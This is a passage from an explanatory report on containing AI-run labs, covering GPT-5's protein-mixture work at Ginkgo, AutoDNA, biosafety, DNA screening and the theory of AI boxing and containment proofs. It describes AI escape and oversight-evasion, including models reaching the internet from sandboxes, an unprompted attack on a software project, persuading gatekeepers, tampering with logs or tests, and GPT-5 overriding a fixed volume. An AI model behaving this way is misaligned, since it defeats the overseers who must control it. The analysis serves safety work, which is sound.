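Combining different kinds of sensor works better, because they tend to fail for different reasons. Steam may interfere with a camera but not a temperature probe. The laboratory can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. A signal from one sensor might be enough to switch off a hotplate, since a false alarm would do little harm. An order to evacuate might require confirmation from a second sensor. For a fast or deadly hazard such as a toxic gas, though, one reliable detector should be enough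 to trigger an evacuation.

Before connecting a monitor to its robots, a laboratory could run it silently for a few weeks and count the alarms it would have raised. Someone would have to review each one to decide whether it was false. Chemist Eye normally stores no camera images, to protect people's privacy, so staff would have to agree to let the trial keep the image that triggered each alarm.

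## GPT-5 at Ginkgo and the AutoDNA laboratory: containing experiments in biology

A room camera cannot detect escaped bacteria, which multiply wherever they find food, and an infected person may feel well for days. Biologists have nevertheless handed a good deal of experimental design to AI. Two of the most ambitious trials so far avoided the hardest part of containment because neither grew anything alive in its main experiment.

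OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a cloud laboratory in Boston. Over six months, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein, and robots tested them. The technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports that 29,527 of those mixtures were in the six main rounds. It gives the lowest cost as $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the $698 of the best published recipe.

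### What GPT-5 could choose

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians grow bacteria, break them open and keep the machinery that builds proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with building blocks and a source of energy. The protein in this project glows green, so a brighter well contains more of it.

Each reaction had a volume of 20 microlitres, less than half a drop. The DNA, the bacterial extract and a basic buffer took up 9 microlitres. GPT-5 chose the contents of the other 11 from a list of salts, sugars, amino acids and similar ingredients. It designed 78 mixtures for each plate, and the robots made four copies of each mixture.

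Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots, and GPT-5 could only fill in a form listing ingredients and volumes. It did not choose the DNA, so it could not change which protein the reactions made. This gave it less control over its experiments than most of the agents described so far have had.

A command gate then checked that each form had the right plate layout, included the required controls and copies, used only ingredients in stock, and kept every volume within the permitted range. Many designs failed, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as were needed.

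These checks test whether the robots can run a design. Smith and colleagues describe no check for hazardous mixtures, and with these ingredients the project hardly needed one. The safeguard was the ingredient list, which people controlled.

GPT-5 repeatedly proposed new ingredients in its laboratory notes, more than 20 in all. The team bought those it could find on sale and added them to the list of ingredients that designs could use. Several ended up in the best mixtures. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested were not for sale, so they were left off the list. Commercial availability is a reasonable filter for a project like this one, but it is a poor guide to danger. In riskier work, the best time for a safety review is probably when somebody adds an item to the list, because every later design can use it.

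### Two bad plates out of 480

Smith and colleagues found basic design flaws in two plates after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more ingredients, and the wells received more than 20 microlitres. The gate had allowed this, and the team changed it so that it could not happen again. Yunxin Joy Jiao of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that GPT-5, given new ingredients, "tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could".

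In the other, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. The wells received only two kinds of sugar and made no protein. A mistake in the other direction would probably have produced volumes above the gate's upper limits.

Two failures in 480 plates is a good record, and neither did any harm. The buffer plate is more instructive for containment because GPT-5, while trying to do what the researchers wanted, changed a value they had assumed was fixed. An AI that designs hundreds of plates will test the limits of its permissions even if it isn't trying to escape them, so a gate needs to enforce the fixed values as well as the adjustable ones.

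From the fourth round on, GPT-5 also had a computer, internet access and the gate's code. Sharing the code makes sense because a model can then correct a design before submitting it, but it also makes any gap in the gate easier to find. A laboratory that shares the code should use a machine the model cannot modify to run the copy that accepts or rejects designs.

### The work that people kept

The paper describes human involvement as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials, which slightly understates it. According to its list of contributions, eight people did the loading and manual experiments, six monitored the laboratory remotely, and others made the bacterial extract, the DNA and the stock solutions.

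People also fixed problems that GPT-5 could only point out. In its early notes, GPT-5 wrote that results from copies of the same mixture had a variation of more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately and replaced others that were forming solids. The typical variation fell to 17%. OpenAI acknowledges that the project needed human oversight to improve the protocol and handle materials.

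So trained people who knew what was in the bottles were regularly in the room. This was an accidental safeguard, and Coscientist's trials had a similar one because people carried the plates by hand.

### Why nothing in the wells could spread

Bacterial extract can build proteins, but it cannot grow or divide, so any that leaks from a well will not multiply, and it soon dries out or breaks down. The better mixtures made roughly 15 micrograms of protein per well, which weighs far less than a grain of salt. A few whole bacteria may survive when the cells are broken open to make the extract, but they belong to a standard laboratory strain that does not normally make people ill.

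However, a cell-free reaction will make whatever protein its DNA encodes, so the method's safety depends on the DNA. When Smith and colleagues put DNA for twelve other proteins into one of the optimised mixtures, nine were produced in detectable amounts, so the recipe evidently works for more than the one harmless protein used to develop it. An agent that could choose or order its own DNA would need much stricter containment than GPT-5 had, even if its experiments used no living cells.

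The low hazard also comes from the cell-free project rather than the laboratory itself. A reporter who toured the laboratory for WKNO's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) saw one-armed robots in glass cases and a track carrying dishes between them. One of the dishes held live cells. A plate sent to the wrong machine in the cell-free project wastes some sugar, but a misplaced dish of live cells could contaminate someone else's experiment. Ginkgo co-founders Jason Kelly and Reshma Shetty said on the tour that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints.

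### AutoDNA: agents that write the procedure too

AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives AI a much larger share of the work. A user types a request in ordinary language. Agents then search the literature, choose reagents, write a procedure, turn it into code for the instruments, run it and use the results to improve the next attempt. The laboratory can make, copy and read DNA.

The most detailed account of AutoDNA's safeguards is an early version of *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In the main demonstration, AutoDNA stored a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking in DNA and read it back. This took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, and people only topped up the reagents. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026) reports that the count had by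 then reached 11,382 operations and that the data came back without errors. People still restocked supplies and maintained the machines.

| | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Ingredients and volumes | The whole procedure, including reagents and the order of steps |
| Who writes the instrument code | Ginkgo's staff | An agent |
| What checks the plan | Fixed software | Mostly other agents, with software for scheduling |
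| What the checks look for | Whether the robots can run the design | Whether reagents are in stock, the code is complete and instruments are free |
| What people do | Prepare and load materials, fix the protocol, monitor remotely | Restock and maintain |
| Why the hazard was low | No living cells, and DNA for a harmless protein | Strands too short to encode anything |

AutoDNA's internal checks catch errors. While preparing a test for genetic material, the programming agent found that its code never added reagent to the wells, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. It also inferred, without being told, that the tubes needed lids during heating. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, a Chinese news report on the *Nature* version, adds that the system checks programs and tracks each instrument's state.

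But these checks, like Ginkgo's, are about whether an experiment will work. The early paper does not describe any biosafety measures or any step that compares a requested DNA sequence with a list of hazardous ones.

This hardly mattered in the demonstration, because the quotation was spread over 78 strands of eight letters each, and eight letters are too few to encode even three of a protein's building blocks. AutoDNA's chemistry also limits strand length. Each attempt to add a letter succeeds about 97.7% of the time, so about 83% of eight-letter strands come out complete. At 100 letters the share would fall to about 10%, and at 300 to about 0.1%. This limit is not a reliable safeguard, because improving the yield is one of the agents' tasks.

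Wu and colleagues want to offer AutoDNA as a service to non-specialists. A plain-language request could then become a physical sample even if nobody who understands the biology had read it. That is a strong reason to build a hazard check into the laboratory before opening it to the public.

AutoDNA's way of sharing equipment would also need rethinking for living samples. When two users wanted the same heater, the agents moved one experiment to a different machine that could hold the same temperature. The two machines are interchangeable for DNA in a closed tube, but they may not be for a live culture if one stands inside a protective cabinet and the other on an open bench. AutoDNA's descriptions of its instruments cover what each can do and how to operate it, and in a biology laboratory they should also cover which live samples each can safely contain.

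### When the sample is alive

If one bacterium lands in a drop of nutrient broth and the population doubles every half hour, there are about a million bacteria after ten hours, so even a leak too small to notice can matter.

Timing errors are also more serious with living cells. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, planned 20-hour incubations sometimes lasted up to 30 hours. The delay adds some noise to the data from a cell-free reaction, but bacteria that double every half hour could double another twenty times in those 10 extra hours if they had enough food.

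A harmless-looking order can also produce something nobody asked for. Laboratories generally handle human cells at biosafety level 2, one step above the lowest, because the cells may carry a virus that no one has tested for. Growing whatever lives in a soil sample means growing unknown organisms. In both cases, the agent may follow the procedure perfectly, but checking its commands cannot remove the uncertainty about the starting material.

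### Biosafety levels without a biologist in the room

The four biosafety levels cover both how a room is built and how people behave in it. The table gives the general pattern, but national rules differ in the details.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main physical barriers | What it expects of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Ordinary bench, washable surfaces, a sink | Clean hands and careful technique |
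| 2 | Can cause disease, but usually a moderate risk | Restricted access, a safety cabinet for work that may splash or create a mist | Recognising which steps create a mist, and dealing with spills |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | All open work in cabinets, air flowing inwards, two sets of doors | Protective clothing, strict entry and exit routines |
| 4 | Often fatal, frequently with no vaccine or treatment | Sealed rooms, filtered exhaust, treated waste, full suits or sealed cabinets | Small teams with special training |

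Biosafety levels 1 and 2 depend heavily on the behaviour of trained staff, while levels 3 and 4 add a lot of protection through the design of the building. Taking people out of the room therefore removes the largest share of the protection at the lowest levels, which is also where an AI-run laboratory is most likely to start. A robot laboratory that does level 2 work should probably adopt some level 3 engineering, such as inward airflow, to make up for the absence of trained staff.

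A laboratory sets the biosafety level by assessing both the organism and the procedure. Vigorous shaking creates more airborne droplets than gentle stirring, so an agent that changes the procedure halfway through a campaign may invalidate the assessment even if the organism stays the same. The assessment should state which organisms and kinds of step it covers, and the command gate should send anything else to a person.

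There is a good argument that robots make biology safer, because they cannot catch an infection or carry one home, and people are a major source of the microbes that contaminate cultures. Tobias and Wahab note that the cell-culture robot that tested 143 growing conditions kept its mammalian cells free of contamination throughout. Careful handling and closed vessels help both to keep microbes out of a dish and to contain those inside it, though the two tasks are not quite the same.

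### What each barrier does, and how soon a failure shows

Directional airflow works by drawing more air out of a room than the ventilation supplies. This lowers the pressure inside slightly, so when someone opens a door, air flows in from the corridor and germs don't drift out. The outgoing air may pass through a high-efficiency filter, which stops at least 99.97% of particles of about 0.3 micrometres, close to the hardest size to catch.

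A glass case like those around Ginkgo's robots needs suitable airflow and filters to work as a safety cabinet. Some clean benches blow filtered air over the sample and out into the room, which protects the sample but not the people nearby. The common type of biosafety cabinet protects both by drawing air in at the front opening and sending filtered air down over the work. A fast-moving robot arm can disturb this airflow, so engineers need to test the cabinet with the robot moving inside it.

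Laboratories need to treat waste before it leaves. Most use an autoclave, which kills microbes with pressurised steam. The temperature record shows immediately whether a cycle reached its target. Technicians test whether the cycle killed microbes by including a sample of hardy spores and then trying to grow them.

The delays below are typical figures.

| Measure | What it stops or detects | Delay before a result or a failure shows | Does it assume a trained person in the room? |
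|---|---|---|---|
| Inward airflow with a pressure sensor | Air escaping from the room | Seconds | No |
| Exhaust filter | Particles in outgoing air | Blockage shows at once; a small leak may go unnoticed until the next test, often a year away | No, except for tests and replacement |
| Particle counter | Airborne particles, living or not | About a minute | No |
| Autoclave | Live organisms in waste | End of the cycle for temperature; hours to two days for the spore test | Usually, to load it |
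| Genetic test of a swab | Organisms the test was designed to find | A few hours | Usually, to take the swab |
| Microbial sampling on growth plates | Living microbes that grow under the chosen conditions | Two to five days, sometimes longer | Usually, to place and read the plates |
| Gloves, careful technique and spill clean-up | Exposure and spread | Depends on somebody noticing | Yes |

A laboratory can learn little about biology from its fast sensors. A particle counter uses a laser to count specks in the air, and it cannot reliably distinguish a spore from dust. A jump in the count is a reason to stop and look, but a normal count does not rule out a leak. The growth plates can show that something living is present, but only days later.

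The ordinary routine for a spill depends on a person who sees the dish fall, warns the others, leaves while the droplets settle, and comes back with disinfectant. A robot that doesn't detect the fall may drive or reach through the spill and carry it to the next machine. Software can take over part of this routine by treating a missing dish as a possible spill and stopping all movement nearby, but a person will usually still have to clean up.

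### An agent works faster than a culture grows

In the last three rounds at Ginkgo, the laboratory ran 238 plates in two months, or about four a day. If a similar project used living cells and a contamination test that took five days, the agent would have designed and run about 20 more plates, with some 1,500 mixtures, by the time a bad result arrived. Some of those designs would rest on data from contaminated samples.

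A human team faces the same delay but usually does far less work while it waits. A faster test would help, but quarantine is simpler. The laboratory would keep every plate sealed until its test result came back, and let nothing leave the building before then, while the agent went on designing. It would need more incubators and storage, and it would have to limit the number of untested plates, since a fault that affects one may affect them all.

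Quarantine does not help a technician who has already breathed something in. Symptoms can take days or weeks to appear, and people often mistake them for an ordinary cold. A laboratory that logs which organisms were in open containers in each room, and who went in to restock, can at least connect an illness with an experiment later. AI-run laboratories should be good at keeping such logs, because their software already records nearly everything the machines do.

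### Who checks the order

A laboratory that wants a piece of DNA usually buys it from a specialist supplier. Many suppliers check that the customer is a real organisation with a plausible reason for buying, and use software to compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. An expert reviews any match. Sequence screening works best for known hazards, but AI is getting better at designing new sequences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that kill *E. coli* bacteria. For designs like these, suppliers have to rely more on checking who is ordering and why.

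AutoDNA shows why screening by suppliers is not enough. A laboratory that makes its own DNA doesn't order it from a supplier, so the check has to take place between the agent and the synthesis machine. The command gate is the natural place for it, provided that the agent can't change the gate or its list of hazards.

Cloud laboratories need to screen more than sequences, because a customer may send in living material, request a series of steps and have the product shipped elsewhere. When the customer is an AI agent, the laboratory also has to know which person or organisation the agent is working for. A sensible rule would require a named, verified human to take responsibility for each biological order before it runs.

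The law requires little of this screening. Under the main US policy, a framework that the White House issued in 2024, researchers with federal funding are supposed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace that framework. The UK's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union, but the European Parliament and member governments must adopt the proposal before it binds anyone. Governments have been rewriting these policies, so a laboratory should check the current text before relying on any of them.

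None of the three was written mainly for cloud laboratories, but these laboratories still have to obey the rules that apply to any laboratory. In the United States, for instance, anyone who holds a listed dangerous pathogen must register with the federal government, no matter what software plans the experiments. For ordinary organisms, though, screening customers' experiments appears to be largely up to the company.

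### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which carries the official description, says the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. It will first work on detecting biological threats sooner and speeding up vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

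OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, mostly as computing, model credits, access to models and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will contribute research and tools. If OpenAI and Anthropic provide the full amount, two thirds of the launch resources will come from firms whose models are among the risks the lab must address. This reliance makes the terms of access to their models important, though it need not compromise the lab's work. A biosecurity lab without access to the best models would be much less useful.

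Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the lab as part of a British habit of setting up institutions outside existing departments to study and use AI. The lab is not a regulator, and neither of its first tasks involves inspecting or licensing AI-run laboratories. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported when the lab was announced that details of its remit and operations had yet to emerge.

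The lab could still help to contain robot laboratories. Much of the difficulty in biology comes from waiting days for a sample to grow, and better early detection could shorten that wait. A test that identified live contamination within an hour would let a laboratory stop its agent after one plate instead of twenty. It is not yet clear whether the lab will work on this kind of indoor monitoring as well as on outbreaks among the public.

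### Do the rules lag, and does it matter?

The worry that the rules are lagging is reasonable. Biosafety rules assume that a responsible scientist describes an experiment, a committee or safety officer reviews it, and trained staff carry it out. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 designed a few hundred new mixtures a day, too many for a committee to review one by one. The US rules on listed pathogens also require a security check on each person with access, and it is hard to see what an equivalent check on an AI agent would be. Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND told Hindustan Times that the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now, while nobody knows how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance.

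One argument for physical containment is that a filter catches a droplet whether a student or GPT-5 ordered the experiment. Inward airflow, sealed vessels and autoclaves also work regardless of anyone's intentions, and engineers have decades of experience with them. Tobias and Wahab take much the same view, that supervising these laboratories only slightly extends ordinary laboratory safety. A laboratory can also install a filter this year without waiting for legislation.

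The reply is convincing about leaks, as long as the room was built for the organism that is actually in it. If an agent's order brings in something more dangerous than the safety assessment allowed for, a level 2 room still provides only level 2 containment. The surest remedy is to keep the laboratory's organisms and DNA in a locked store that the robots cannot open, so that a person has to hand over anything new.

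Barriers around a room also don't contain material that the laboratory chooses to send out. Cloud laboratories send their customers results and sometimes samples. Once a sample has been sealed in a tube and shipped, the airflow, filters and autoclave can no longer contain it, so the only protection left is the decision to release it. RAND proposes combining several layers, including restricted access, screening of materials, detection of misuse and deterrence, because no single safeguard is enough. In an AI-run laboratory, the release of a sample is a good point to require a human signature. Samples are released far less often than experiments are run, so a person has time to read what they are signing.

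## The sealed box: why highly capable AI is thought hard to contain

Airflow, filters and signatures suit an agent that makes ordinary mistakes. AI safety researchers have long worried about an agent that is cleverer than its overseers and works towards something they do not want. The best-known proposal for containing such a system is the AI box, which involves running it on a sealed computer and controlling everything that passes between it and people. Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, similarly describe boxing as control over both what goes in and what comes out.

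Many people who have studied the sealed box doubt that it could contain a highly capable AI for long. One reason is a mathematical proof, though it covers less than its title suggests. Another is that a box is useful only if something comes out of it, which is a problem for laboratories even if no AI ever tries to escape.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem began with ordinary software. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs confidential data through someone else's program. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but they do not stop it from sending its owner the data it needs for the job. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. Such a leak usually leaves no sign, so it is harder to detect than a calculation error, which the customer may find by checking the answer.

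Total isolation would solve the problem, because a program that never calls another program cannot send anything through one. But Lampson considered total isolation "quite impractical", since a program depends on the operating system for almost everything. The alternative is to let the program call software that the customer trusts, and to confine any other software it calls. Somebody then has to find and block every route by which information could leave through the trusted software. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

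Legitimate outputs carry information too. For example, the program's owner has to see the bill, which depends on the work done. Restricting the form of the bill can cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eliminating the leak takes much more effort, and Lampson acknowledged that a customer might accept a small leak of known size.

Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next. An agent in a self-driving laboratory breaks this rule by design, because it has to remember what the last experiment showed.

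### Boxing in *Superintelligence*

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to an AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. He divided the ways of controlling such an AI into motivation selection, which tries to give it good goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do whatever its goals are. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists four kinds of capability control from the book, and most have a rough equivalent in the laboratories described so far.

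| Method | How it limits the AI | Nearest laboratory equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Physical or informational barriers, with few sensors and controls | A sandbox, or a short list of machines the agent may use |
| Incentives | The AI depends on rewards that people control | None |
| Stunting | Slower hardware or poorer data | Switching off web access, as in Coscientist's colour task |
| Tripwires | Automatic shutdown if the AI gets too dangerous | A rule that halts a campaign after repeated faults |

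Bostrom saw a dilemma in boxing. Complete isolation gives up the enormous benefits a superintelligence might bring, but any channel of communication, however narrow, leaves some risk. One compromise is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and releasing an answer only when they all agree. This would catch an error that only one oracle makes, but it would help much less if they all learned the same mistake from similar training data.

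For these reasons, Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement to giving an AI good goals, and mostly as a way to give researchers time to work on those goals.

### A container for testing

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives the box a more modest purpose, to make tests of artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and their results trustworthy. An AGI is an AI that can match people at most mental tasks. A team that builds one may not know how capable it is or what it is trying to do until they test it, and the test itself may be dangerous if the system is capable enough.

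Their example is an AI that learns to play a video game and whose only goal is a high score. Even without malice, it would treat a bug in the game as part of the game, and would have the same reason to exploit a bug in the computer running it. They also expect an AI that knows about a test to have an incentive to pass it, even if the test is for a property the AI lacks.

This is why the container has to protect the evidence as well as the outside world. The AI should be unable to alter its logs, remove its tripwires or examine them in detail. Researchers should be able to rerun a test with the same result, then restore the hardware to a clean state. Laboratories can protect logs about as well as anyone, but they cannot rerun a chemical reaction exactly. The Toronto team's replay of recorded measurements is probably the closest practical substitute.

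An air gap, meaning no physical connection to outside networks, does not meet these requirements. It does not stop an AI from tampering with the test or the machine, and developers may connect the machine to a network themselves to get around a technical problem. A box can also have an opening that nobody knows about. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed.

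*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) found that every major product for isolating software had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. It therefore recommends several barriers of different kinds, with alarms between them, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the others. If a digital twin and a barrier filter use the same wrong heat of reaction, for example, both can fail together.

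People are also a weak point. In a series of role-plays, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeeper to let it out, even though they would have earned money by refusing. Others later repeated the result. Babcock and colleagues conclude that people should not talk to an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence, and that above a higher level even its log files need careful handling. A few role-plays between people are weak evidence about machines, but they suggest that a gatekeeper's resolve is less reliable than a barrier.

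The 2017 guidelines also say that containment is not a long-term solution. They propose using it while developing an AI that shares human values and does not resist correction, which would not need to be contained.

### The proof that no program can check every program

Alfonseca and colleagues went further and argued that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, in a paper that appeared online in 2016 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. Their proof builds on the halting problem from computer science.

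Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever. The proof starts by assuming that such a program, called Halt, exists. Somebody could then write a second program that reads the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. The second program runs forever if Halt returns yes and stops if Halt returns no. When the second program receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halt predicts. Halt is wrong in this case, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct, so it cannot exist.

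Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a harm-checker, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and says correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people. To show that it cannot exist, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and input I and does two things in order:

1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. Do something harmful.

In a laboratory, the harmful step might be opening a reactor's feed valve and leaving it open. HaltHarm reaches that step only if T finishes.

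| T running on I | What HaltHarm does | Correct answer from the harm-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes | Goes on to the harmful step | Harmful |
| Runs forever | Never gets to the harmful step | Harmless |

Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether T finishes, they would put it inside HaltHarm and use the harm-checker to check whether the combination is harmful. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, so no program can be a perfect harm-checker.

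For example, suppose T checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that there is no such number. To decide whether this version of HaltHarm would ever open the valve, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

To apply this theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program and has at least one harmful action available. They call it containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Since nothing can predict harm correctly in every case, they conclude that no program can provide containment in this sense.

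A related result, Rice's theorem, implies that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether that program is superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not depend on the system being intelligent. It applies equally to the scripts in the Hein Lab, because a student's Python script can also run any computation and then open a valve. Yet RABIT stops many dangerous commands from those scripts.

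RABIT does this by checking each command as it arrives, without predicting what the script will eventually do. A gate of this kind could let the computation inside HaltHarm run indefinitely and refuse the valve command if it ever came. The gate would still have to recognise the command as harmful. That can be hard, as the unwritten hazards that LabGuard misses show, but it is hard because of the chemistry rather than the halting problem.

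The definition of "containable" is also strict, since it requires a control strategy to block everything harmful and allow everything else. If the strategy only had to block harm, the problem would be trivial, because a gate could refuse every request. A more useful gate would approve the requests it can show to be safe and refuse the rest. The theorem implies that a gate that checks whole programs and never approves a harmful one must sometimes refuse a harmless one, but it does not establish how often.

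Programmers already accept this trade-off. The compiler for the language Rust, which turns code into a working program, rejects some programs that would run correctly because it cannot confirm that they use memory safely. The programmer then rewrites them in a form it can check. An agent could likewise resubmit a simpler plan. The loss is greater in research, where the experiments that a gate cannot judge may be the most informative.

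Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. But they argue that nobody could restrict a superintelligence that tightly, because it would take in the state of the whole world and people would want its help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

In a laboratory, however, the restriction can apply to the instructions the AI sends to the robots instead of to the AI itself. GPT-5 could reason about Ginkgo's protein mixtures without restriction, but the robots received only a form with ingredients and volumes. Such a form is a finite list with no hidden computation, so ordinary software can check every line.

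A time limit also removes the logical obstacle. If the laboratory cuts off each program after an hour, a checker can run it in isolation for an hour on the same input and see whether it reaches the valve command. This works less well when the program responds to live sensor readings, which the checker would not have in advance.

Another common reply is that the halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite. This is true but of little use, because a program with just 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

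People can also settle particular cases without a general method. Alfonseca and colleagues use very small abstract machines to show how hard prediction can be. When they wrote, there were about 40 machines with only five working states that nobody had proved would run forever. An online collaboration finished classifying the five-state machines in 2024, but the classification took decades and these machines are far simpler than any laboratory script, so the result is only modestly reassuring.

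For chemistry, the most useful reply is that a laboratory can limit some kinds of harm without examining any program. Suppose the ingredients in a sealed cabinet could release at most 30 kJ, whatever they turned into, and the cabinet can absorb 60 kJ without damage. No sequence of commands can then release enough chemical heat to break the cabinet. A chemist can estimate the upper limit from the ingredients without knowing how the agent will combine them. The estimate has to include burning in the cabinet's air, and heat from the electric heaters needs a separate limit.

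An energy limit does not cover every hazard, because a small amount of a toxic product may release hardly any heat and a living organism can multiply on very little food. Limits on ingredients and starting organisms help with these cases, but someone who understands the hazards has to set them.

The theorem therefore rules out a perfect judge of programs, but no laboratory needs to build one. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs every day without proof of safety, and that nothing terrible usually happens. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their worry is fair, but it depends on how such a system might behave, not on the theorem.

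### Would an agent test its limits?

The 2016 and 2017 containment papers predict that a highly capable AI, unlike ordinary software, would look for gaps in its container because of what the researcher Steve Omohundro called basic AI drives. On this view, almost any goal gives an AI some reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and avoid interference, because these help it achieve that goal. Babcock and colleagues allow that the thesis may be false but argue that it is still a useful worst case to design for.

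The argument no longer rests on theory alone. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a model acted against a real software project without being instructed to. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. No sandbox failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. None of the laboratory agents described so far has done anything comparable, but they have had fewer opportunities.

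Today's low risk may be due more to what models cannot yet do than to the barriers around them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, judged that catastrophic risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. If that is right, each more capable model gives less reason to expect low risk, even if the safeguards stay the same. In November, METR again found the risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

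A laboratory should therefore repeat its safety tests when it changes the model, as it would after replacing a robot arm. Even if the old agent never probed its limits, that is little evidence of how its successor will behave.

### Useful results have to leave the box

A sealed box may also fail to prevent harm even if the AI never escapes, because people will use the results of its experiments. If the AI understands the work better than its overseers do, those results may cause harm outside the box. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who considered a perfectly leakproof box impossible, or at least pointless.

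The obvious objection is that the opening in the box can be very small. The Toronto agent's main question was which of six oxidants made the most dye, and the answer carries less than 3 bits of information. People had reviewed all six options beforehand, so no possible answer could surprise them. Babcock and colleagues discuss this approach of limiting an AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions, and consider it effective against an AI that tries to persuade people to let it out.

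Narrow answers work for screening, where people write the list and the agent ranks it, but not for invention. A procedure for making a new material might run to two pages and contain thousands of bits, and its value lies in the parts nobody had thought of.

A physical sample can carry more out of the box than a written answer, because it may contain by-products that no instrument measured. Holding samples until a separate laboratory has analysed them would reduce this risk but cause some delay.

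### People act on what comes out

A result can do harm only when someone uses it, so people have a chance to check it first. This is a strong objection to the argument, because checking is a normal part of science. The Toronto team made a comparison sample to confirm that the agent had identified the dye correctly. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment with its own reagents and instruments, so that the check did not depend on the agent's equipment or records.

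Repeating an experiment is better at catching false results than at catching overlooked consequences of true ones. Suppose an agent finds a fast, high-yield reaction in a tiny vial, and other chemists confirm it. A manufacturer then runs the reaction in a vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall. The vessel holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times as much surface to lose heat through, so each litre gets a tenth of the cooling. A reaction that was harmless in the vial might overheat in the vessel, even though the agent's report was entirely correct.

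Chemical engineers know this problem well and test for it before scaling up. The premise is weakest where a profession routinely runs such tests, and stronger where people are in a hurry or the result is so new that nobody knows which test to run.

### Experiments teach the agent things its overseers do not know

A sealed AI without a laboratory can reason only from what people have given it, but an agent that runs experiments sees new facts before anyone else does and can choose experiments that answer its own questions. Over a long campaign, it may come to understand a family of reactions much better than the people who approved the first experiments.

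Laboratory software logs nearly every command and measurement, so the agent need not have any observations that its overseers lack. But the overseers would still have to interpret the data. A person who opened Ginkgo's files at the end of the project would have to find the patterns that GPT-5 had been using to choose the next plate.

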